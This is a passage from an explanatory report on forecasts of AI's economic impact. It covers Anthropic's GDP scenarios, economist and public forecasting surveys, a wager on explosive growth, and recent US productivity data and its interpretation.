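- capability, the share of all work that AI could do or speed up
- adoption, the share of that work for which people use AI
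- autonomy, the share of AI's work that it does without a person
- time saved on each task
- ease of changing occupation, measured by how effective a job search is outside a worker's old group compared with inside it

The paper's scenarios also differ in how many new tasks AI creates for people and how fast growing occupations advertise jobs.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
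|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Time saved on that work | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

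The 2030 values are assumptions, but the mid-2026 values have some basis in data. The 14% comes from records of how people used Claude at work in late 2025. The adoption value of 10% is a rough estimate from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI, lowered because those firms use it for few of their tasks. For time saved, Korinek and colleagues rely on evidence from trials and leading firms instead of Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations, which implies a fivefold speed-up and exceeds even the extreme scenario's figure.

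### From inputs to GDP in the substantial scenario

In the substantial scenario, AI could affect 30% of work and people use it for 40% of that, so it does 12% of all work. A time saving of 36% is a gain of 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60% of national income, so Hulten's theorem gives:

0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2% more TFP

The exact solution is 2.9%, because the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and human tasks hold back some of the gain. Slightly faster research brings the total to 3.1%.

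GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than the usual multiplier of 1.5 would give, and most of the gain comes from investment. AI does three quarters of its work without a person, so firms need computers and data centres for work they used to pay wages for. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. By the standard accounting formula, the extra capital adds about 5.4 points to GDP, TFP adds about 3.1, and slightly lower employment subtracts about 0.5.

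Labour's share of income falls for the same reason. AI automates 9% of all work and new tasks replace a quarter of that, so people lose a net 6.75% of their work. Taking 6.75% off labour's 60% share leaves 56%, close to the model's exact answer. The average wage is only 2.1% higher because capital becomes more expensive and its owners receive part of the gain. It would be 5.5% higher if firms could add capital without paying more for it.

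Cognitive employment falls by 3.9%, while employment in other occupations grows by 4.6%. Former office workers struggle to get the new jobs, so unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
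| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario raises TFP by 0.7% by 2030, about as much as Acemoglu expects over a decade, so a lower outcome is plausible.

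In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half the gap to their new market level each year. If wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42% lower, with no extra unemployment among cognitive workers. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would hardly change, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

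GDP can also rise while workers become worse off. In a variant that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and a shortage of capital, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay is lower.

### The claim of a doubling every four and a half years

Growth of 15% a year doubles an economy in five years, not the 4.5 years given on Anthropic's website. The figures differ because the model measures growth as a change in logarithms, and a logarithmic change of 15.4% equals ordinary growth of about 16.6%, which doubles output in 4.5 years. The paper rounds the doubling time for income per person to five years.

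The model stops at the start of 2030, so it does not simulate a doubling. The 15.4% is for a single year, in which, by the paper's formulas, AI's share of all work rises from about 17% to 30%. At that pace, AI would take over all cognitive work in roughly two and a half more years, and growth would then need another source, such as robots.

### How the model holds up

The extreme scenario requires almost $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, or more than half of current US GDP. Its capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. In the model, capital is about 3.5 times GDP, so the extra capital is worth about $65 trillion, and firms have to build it in three and a half years. Foreign savers could finance some of it, but the world now saves only about $30 trillion a year.

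Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than historical saving rates imply. They defend this by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and companies build it within a year or two. When they make capital harder to obtain, the GDP gain falls from 32.4% to 21.3% in the extreme scenario and from 8.3% to 6.4% in the substantial one. The 21.3% gain still requires about $39 trillion of extra capital.

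The model also covers only supply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that it leaves out whether anyone can buy the extra output. When many people lose their income, they normally spend less, and firms respond by cutting more jobs. The extreme scenario has 11.9% unemployment, above the peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, but no fall in spending. Its output could be sold only if the owners of capital spent or invested nearly all of their extra income.

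Anthropic says the model leaves out policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption and possible catastrophes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Most of these would lower growth, although heavy government spending during a slump could raise it.

Two other simplifications probably make the results too low. The model leaves out robots that take over physical work, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also gives AI little influence on research. Research spending is a share of GDP that rises at the same rate with or without AI, so AI adds to it only by raising GDP. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in the extreme scenario. New ideas also do not improve AI, so the model cannot produce the ever-accelerating growth that Davidson and colleagues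 simulated. Users who expect AI to improve itself have to enter higher values for capability and time saved.

Eighteen economists commented on a draft, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results, and it lists their remaining criticisms without saying who made them:

- Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.
- Some saw the extreme case as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.
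- Several wanted a clearer statement that the model ignores the demand created by building data centres.
- More than one thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Their earlier comments did change the model, which now lets AI raise the return to capital and lets wages in the two groups of occupations diverge.

### The public's answers

For the paper, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. It did not ask about GDP. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs and ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who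 answered every question needed for 2030.

In the median result, GDP is 8.6% above the path without AI and growth is 5.3%, very close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's website gives the GDP figure as 10%.) Half of the individual results lie between 3% and 19%.

These results depend heavily on how Korinek and colleagues interpreted the answers. Each of the eight tasks counts as about 12% of knowledge work, so bookkeeping has the same weight as a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to manage six tasks by 2030, which the researchers read as 71% of knowledge work. But the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 27% of their own hours. That would be about 17% of all work, less than in the modest scenario.

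Korinek and colleagues asked how much time today's AI saves, so the answers may be too low for 2030. They took the inputs they had not asked about from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards it. The survey is better evidence of what people think AI will be able to do than of how much growth they expect.

### How the $44 trillion figure spread

On 17 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. Financial Express quotes him as saying, "One internal economic model suggests that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030". He made this conditional on AI models spreading into the economy in the coming year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he presented the scenario as extreme. He also told the audience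 that the figure sounded "very outlandish".

The model reaches $44 trillion only if adoption is fast and AI can do about 80% of cognitive work, saves more than half the time on each task, does 90% of its work without people and creates no new tasks for them. Firms also have to find the extra capital.

News outlets made the $44 trillion figure less conditional as they repeated it. Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes a model "forecasting that under certain conditions" output could rise by almost 50%. The headline of The News' *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* says the model "forecasts" the figure, and the article says output could nearly double. Reaching $44 trillion would be a 44% rise from the current $30.8 trillion that Asianet Newsable gives, and ordinary growth would account for about $3 trillion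 of the increase. Financial Express correctly explains that the figure is not a prediction, but it says AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks, whereas in the paper AI performs just under half of cognitive work.

Clark also said that such growth implies new industries and inventions. That may be true of a real economy growing at 15%, but almost all of the extra growth in the model comes from automating existing office work and adding capital.

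His own expectations have been lower. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an earlier episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he predicted growth of 3% to 5%, between the modest and substantial scenarios. When the model came out in September, he said AI would improve very fast but enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*.

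Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that growth of 10% a year or more may be possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, has written of growth of 30% a year and even repeated doublings within a year. Of the paper's three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range, and none comes near Aschenbrenner's. The IMF, which hosted Clark's lecture, estimated in *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth.

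According to Nolan, Moll thinks the industry's figures are high because insiders extrapolate from their own part of the technology sector to the whole economy. Insiders may also know more than outsiders about how fast AI is improving, but that knowledge helps less with predicting adoption, investment or consumer demand.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), the company was reportedly close to going public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It was preparing to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion a year, about the size of US GDP. That figure is the revenue it would earn if it captured the entire market, not a sales forecast.

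The interest does not make the model wrong, and Anthropic published the inputs, the low scenario and the high unemployment along with the $44 trillion. But the model gives little support for a market of that size in the United States alone. Without AI, wages for all US cognitive work would total about $12.5 trillion in 2030, and wages for the work that AI does in the extreme scenario would total about $6 trillion.

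## What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked members of the public to predict US growth directly, and they expected it to average 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2029. Anthropic's model, run on the public's views of AI, gave 5.3% for 2029. The two figures differ in method as well as in the people and years they cover.

A critic can change any input to a model and see the result. But that result doesn't reflect anything left out of the equations, such as wars or a fall in immigration, and it usually comes without probabilities. Survey respondents can take such factors into account and say how sure they are, but nobody can check their reasoning step by step, and their answers may be inconsistent.

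Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and 14 co-authors ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Two of them, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have also co-written papers on how AI could make growth explosive. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The questions took an average of eight hours to answer.

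### Three speeds of AI progress

Karger and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was. An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, do half of one-day freelance programming jobs, unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
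| Moderate | Run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Outdo people at most mental and physical tasks, shorten research from years to months or days, help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios describe only what AI can do. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay the use of AI. Every group rated the rapid scenario the least likely. The AI experts gave it a 16% probability, only slightly higher than the economists did.

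### Growth of 2.5%, or about 3.5% if AI improves rapidly

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first with everything considered and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
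| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress, which matches the median of all respondents together for 2045–2049.

The economists' 2.5% forecast matches the probability-weighted average of their scenario forecasts, which are 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts in the paper's comparison are lower, at 1.9% to 2.1%. The economists expect TFP to grow 1.2% a year to 2030, about 0.2 points above the recent average and 0.4 above CBO's projection. If AI accounts for that difference, they expect it to add several times as much to TFP growth as Acemoglu does, an amount roughly in the lower half of the OECD's range.

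The rapid-scenario forecast for 2025–2029 is hard to interpret because it covers years before AI reaches the abilities in the scenario. The forecast for 2045–2049 is more informative because it covers a period about fifteen years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. For those years, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year, less than the 4.1% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

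Part of the reason is that fewer people would work. Economists expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI improves rapidly, which would lower annual growth by about half a percentage point. They expect labour productivity to grow 4.0% a year in that case. Under the rule from Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of 0.3, that growth rate means machines would take over roughly 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950. The rule is only approximate here, because economists also expect labour's share of income to fall. Still, the forecast implies that firms would be slow to hand over tasks that AI could already do better.

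Economists also expect people to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours by 2030, up from around 3% in 2024. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12% of all work and growth reaches 5.4%. The two measures of AI use differ, but similar amounts of use evidently go with very different growth rates.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

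| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist states about their own forecast. The disagreement between economists is nearly all about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

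The economists disagreed about how likely the rapid AI scenario is, with a quarter giving it a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter 20% or more. But because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, this gap changes expected growth by little more than 0.1 points. Even if they raised the probability from 14% to 50%, their average growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.8%. Their forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario vary much more, with a quarter at 2.9% or below and a quarter at 4.5% or above.

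The result therefore depends on who answered. If someone expects rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, raising their probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds almost three points to their expected growth. Cunningham's comparison includes such forecasts. His conclusion may hold for the gap between economists and Epoch AI's model even if it doesn't hold among economists.

The scenarios are also broad enough that two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI systems, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The effect could be larger for 2045–2049, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and any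 disagreement about how AI develops after that also counts as disagreement about the economy.

### Reasons for low and high numbers

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to measurably affect productivity. They also mentioned the time needed to build power stations, chip factories and data centres, as well as trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates.

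In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the effects of an ageing population and political trouble. Some thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure, since it is unclear whether statisticians would count economic activity in space. One economist who forecast 4% growth expected AI to add about two percentage points and to offset forces that would otherwise slow the economy.

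Rapid progress also made respondents less certain about growth. For 2045–2049, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% growth, and the median AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. A quarter of economists saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more, and a quarter of AI experts saw the same chance of about 16% or more. A quarter of economists also saw at least a one-in-ten chance that the economy would not grow in those years. Reasons it might not grow include mass departures from the workforce, social unrest and catastrophes caused by AI.

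These probabilities assume that AI improves rapidly. An economist who gives that scenario a 14% chance, and growth of 10% a one-in-ten chance if AI does improve rapidly, implies a 1.4% chance that both happen.

### The Financial Times poll

In a Financial Times poll published in October 2026, 54% of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe said that many or almost all G20 countries would see significant economic benefits and productivity gains from AI over the next decade. According to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish version of the newspaper's report, they reasoned that a country does not need its own leading AI companies to benefit, because its firms can adopt foreign systems and its consumers can buy cheaper imports.

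The economists worried most about countries with weak infrastructure and countries that sell services AI could replace. Thirty-two of them named African countries as likely to fall behind, and the Philippines is at risk because of its call centres and outsourced office work. Most expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment.

The poll is better evidence about how widely the gains will spread than about their size. World productivity growth has slowed from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to an expected 0.8% this decade, according to World Bank figures in the same article. At that rate, an economist who expects AI to add 0.3 percentage points and one who expects 3 could both call the gain significant.

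The World Economic Forum's September survey of chief economists has the same weakness. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents expected "meaningful productivity gains" from AI within twelve months, a much shorter period than most growth forecasts cover. Both results appear more optimistic than Karger and colleagues' median of 2.5%, but the same beliefs could produce all three.

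### A wager on 15% growth

Some people have bet money on their forecasts. Moll doubts that the conditions for double-digit growth will hold in the next 10 to 15 years. In August 2026, Moll made a bet with the philosopher William MacAskill and others on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms.

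MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on MacAskill's side, against $200,000 from Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above its previous peak, the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. For example, if output per person fell by 10% and then rose by 16% in a year, it would be only about 4% above its old peak. Population counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

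The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. Neither side has to think the chance is exactly 20%, only that it is on the side of that figure that favors them. People who expect fast growth may need to think their chance is somewhat above 20%, since an extra dollar matters less in a much richer country. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has to pay in advance, and the amounts rise with inflation.

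Both sides chose to bet, so the odds reveal little about what economists in general believe. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the disagreement as genuine and favors Moll's side.

In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, reported larger stakes for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000, at the same four-to-one odds. It also placed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other. The August document names neither Patel nor Hanson, so they may have joined later.

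The threshold is high enough that Moll could win even if AI transformed the economy. Growth of 10% a year, far outside the range that most economists in the survey considered likely, would still not be enough for the fast-growth side to win. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with growth of about 16% in 2029, would be barely enough. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, has a higher threshold but allows nine more years. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its previous peak.

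### How reliable the forecasts are

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but no adjustment can correct for any difference in opinion between people who spent eight hours on the questions and people who declined.

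The survey's design may also have pulled answers towards historical growth rates. Respondents saw a graph of past growth beside each question, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have anchored them. Respondents received an hourly rate or a flat fee and could win prizes for well-argued explanations, but not for accuracy. Bets do reward accuracy, but few people are willing to make them.

Experts have recently underestimated how fast scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) would rise. Their expectations for AI seem to be catching up. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same.

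Forecasters who misjudge AI benchmarks may still be right about economic growth. A benchmark score can go from near zero to near perfect in a year or two, but GDP depends on the work of more than 160 million Americans, most of whose jobs change slowly. US growth has not averaged more than 3.5% a year over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. Even the computer boom of the late 1990s raised TFP growth by only about 0.65 percentage points. Anyone who forecast growth of 2% to 3% for the past two decades would have been roughly right, whatever they believed about technology.

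That stability is good evidence for the next few years but weaker evidence for the 2040s. Machines took over human tasks gradually during the period it covers, and a forecaster who always predicts the trend looks accurate until the pace of automation changes. The superforecasters' record isn't decisive either, because they earned it on geopolitical questions.

The forecasts for 2025–2029 will be the first that anyone can check. The median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 4% for average growth in those years, so an average above 4% would be a clear sign that economists had underestimated growth.

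## What the productivity statistics show so far

The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects US growth to average 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. Productivity figures now exist for the first seven quarters of that period. Output per hour is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but economists disagree about whether AI has contributed.

### Labour productivity and TFP

Output per hour in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. These are preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table also covers longer periods and total factor productivity (TFP). The TFP average for 1950–2023 comes from Jones and Tonetti and covers private business.

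| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| TFP | 1950–2023 | 1.2% |
| | 2024 | 1.5% |
| | 2025 | 0.8% |

The BLS has revised recent quarters heavily. It raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1% and cut the first quarter's from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The third-quarter figure will probably change too, because the BLS published it before government statisticians raised GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the whole GDP revision fell on the business sector, which is about three quarters of GDP, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

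Productivity grew faster during the internet boom than it does now, probably at close to 2.7% a year on the BLS measure, compared with a recent average of 2.2%. The 2.7% estimate adds half a point to Aghion and Bunel's figure of 2.2% for 1996–2007, because their series gives only 1% a year for 2008–2017, when the BLS measure grew by about 1.5%.

TFP growth has been weaker. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that output grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital by 2.7%, and labour, measured by both hours and workers' skills, by 1.1%. Output per unit of labour therefore rose by about 1.5%. TFP growth accounted for slightly more than half of this, and the rest came from workers having more equipment and software. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025.

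The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past 70 years into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model estimates a 57% chance that the economy is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, and a 21% chance based on total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity also sped up before TFP in the mid-1990s, and with data only up to 1997 the model gives similarly mixed signals, although a boom had already begun. Today's mixed signals could therefore also accompany a boom, but the comparison rests on one episode, which economists chose because a boom followed.

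### Building data centres and using AI

Spending on data centres adds to GDP growth separately from the gains people make by using AI. Its contribution depends on how much spending increases from one year to the next. If companies spend $500 billion this year and the same next year, that spending adds nothing to next year's growth, and if they cut back, the cut lowers GDP growth.

Imports further reduce how much AI hardware spending adds to growth. Goldman Sachs expects this spending to rise by just over 1.5% of GDP in 2027. If imports make up 75% of the cost, that rise adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth. The bank's chief economist put the net effect for 2025 at roughly zero.

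Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve find a larger contribution in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They reduce the import figure to account for goods that households buy for their own use. On this measure, AI-related investment contributed "meaningfully" to growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the amount varied widely by quarter as imports rose and fell.

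Soto and colleagues' estimate may differ from Goldman's zero because it includes investment unrelated to AI. National accounts have no separate line for AI, so the estimate counts all software investment and all power facilities. Technology companies' spending reports also combine AI with other investment. Servers and network equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses and vehicles.

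The mid-2026 inputs to Anthropic's model imply, as a rough estimate, that people use AI for 1.4% of all work and save 26% to 36% of the time on it. Under the model's formula, this raises total factor productivity by 0.25% to 0.4% in total, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. According to the bank BMO, the Congressional Budget Office assumes the same rate for the next decade, which would make output 1% higher by 2036.

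Data centres also raise labour productivity, because they give each worker more capital. The San Francisco Fed's economists think this explains much of the gap between labour productivity and TFP, so a rise in TFP would be better evidence that the use of AI is itself raising productivity.

### Did AI cause the pickup?

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it leaves out the strong third quarter. They think AI will probably have large and lasting benefits for productivity.

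The BLS figures fit their argument about timing. Productivity grew about as fast over the past year as it has on average since the end of 2019, although firms used far more AI in 2026 than in 2021. If AI had caused the pickup, growth should have risen as use spread. But gains from older information technology may have faded over the same years, as Baily and colleagues suspect, and gains from AI may have replaced them.

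Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, a co-author of *Machines of Mind*, thinks the same pickup is the start of an AI effect. He made this argument in an early 2026 article, which The Decoder summarises in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The government had just cut its count of new jobs by about 403,000, while GDP appeared to have grown by 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. More output from fewer workers meant higher productivity, which he estimated grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade.

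Later data have weakened this case. The estimate of growth in that quarter has fallen from 3.7% to 0.2%. The BLS estimates that output in the private nonfarm business sector rose by 2.6% in 2025, so productivity in that sector could have grown by 2.7% only if hours worked had fallen. Brynjolfsson acknowledged that the data were noisy and that economists would need several more quarters to confirm a trend. He co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI.

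The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure may have driven the GDP growth he cites. This is a good objection to using GDP as evidence but a weaker one for productivity, because the construction workers and engineers add hours as well as output. Building data centres directly raises output per hour only if it draws people into work with above-average output per hour.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas originally wrote that the gains found in trials were not yet visible in national data. In March 2026 he added that the data showed signs of them after a large upward revision. A single revision is weak support, since revisions to later quarters went in both directions.

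Comparisons between industries offer better evidence, because AI should help most where people use it most. Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* describes how economists at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth after ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Productivity growth had sped up most in the industries where workers reported the largest time savings, such as information services. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported in October that the information sector was still growing much faster than usual.

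Keynes points out that more innovative industries may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. Comparing each industry with its own past removes only part of this problem. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut staff, and those cuts would raise their output per worker even without AI. She also notes that uncertainty about tariffs may have made American companies slow to hire.

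Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth. Even if AI caused those gains, it does not explain the national pickup. A small group of industries produced most of that pickup, and adoption explains little about which ones they were. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by exposure to AI and found faster growth in the most exposed group, but the differences in growth between the groups have been much the same for years.

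### How many firms use AI, and for how much

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, based on a Census Bureau survey. Gowder, summarising Allen's note, adds that more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so a jump between earlier and later figures does not mean adoption sped up.

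Other surveys give much higher numbers. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% said their businesses used AI. According to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), 37% of US workers used generative AI tools in August 2025. The Census survey asks about the previous two weeks and includes many small firms, which use AI less than large ones. An employee may also use a chatbot without the firm's owner knowing.

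These counts matter less for productivity than how much work people do with AI. A firm counts as an adopter whether it has rebuilt its customer service around AI or has one employee who uses it to write emails. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. Some of the difference may come from executives overestimating their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

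Officials made the same point about shallow use in October 2026. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF told a Reuters forum that there was "much less" evidence so far of gains in aggregate productivity, Financial Express reports. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, said businesses made little use of AI in their core functions and described "a large gap between exposure and actual use". The OECD and IMF forecasts both depend on firms closing that gap. The OECD still expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to productivity growth in its member countries. The IMF expects AI to add up to 0.5 points a year to world growth over the medium term, less than the 0.8 it gave elsewhere in 2026.

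### What the productivity J-curve predicts

Brynjolfsson explains the delay with the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a major technology arrives, firms have to redesign their work, retrain staff and develop new products before they benefit from it. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this but mostly miss the value of what they create, such as a better process or a trained workforce. Measured productivity therefore dips and later rises steeply, like the letter J.

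Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year reorganising it. Output falls by 10%, and so does measured productivity, although the firm has built something valuable. The next year the ten return to normal work, and the firm produces 8% more than it did originally. Measured productivity rises by 20%, from 90% to 108% of its original level, although the real gain is 8%. The statistics understate progress in the first year and overstate it in the second.

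A theory that predicts a delay can excuse any disappointing result. The J-curve is more useful than that, because it also makes predictions that could fail:

- Firms that reorganise the most should have weaker measured productivity than similar firms for a time, then stronger.
- There should be visible spending on training, new procedures and consultants. A firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions has nothing to recover from.
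- The later rise should appear in TFP, and mainly in the industries that reorganised. More computers per worker would not be enough.

Under the J-curve theory, Brynjolfsson's claim that the United States had already begun to "harvest" its investment looks premature. TFP growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in 2025, and spending on AI was still rising quickly, so the unmeasured costs should have been growing too. The J-curve also poorly explains why the effect has been small so far. If people use AI for only 1.4% of work, and mostly outside core functions, firms have probably not reorganised enough to cause a large dip, and low use is the simpler explanation.

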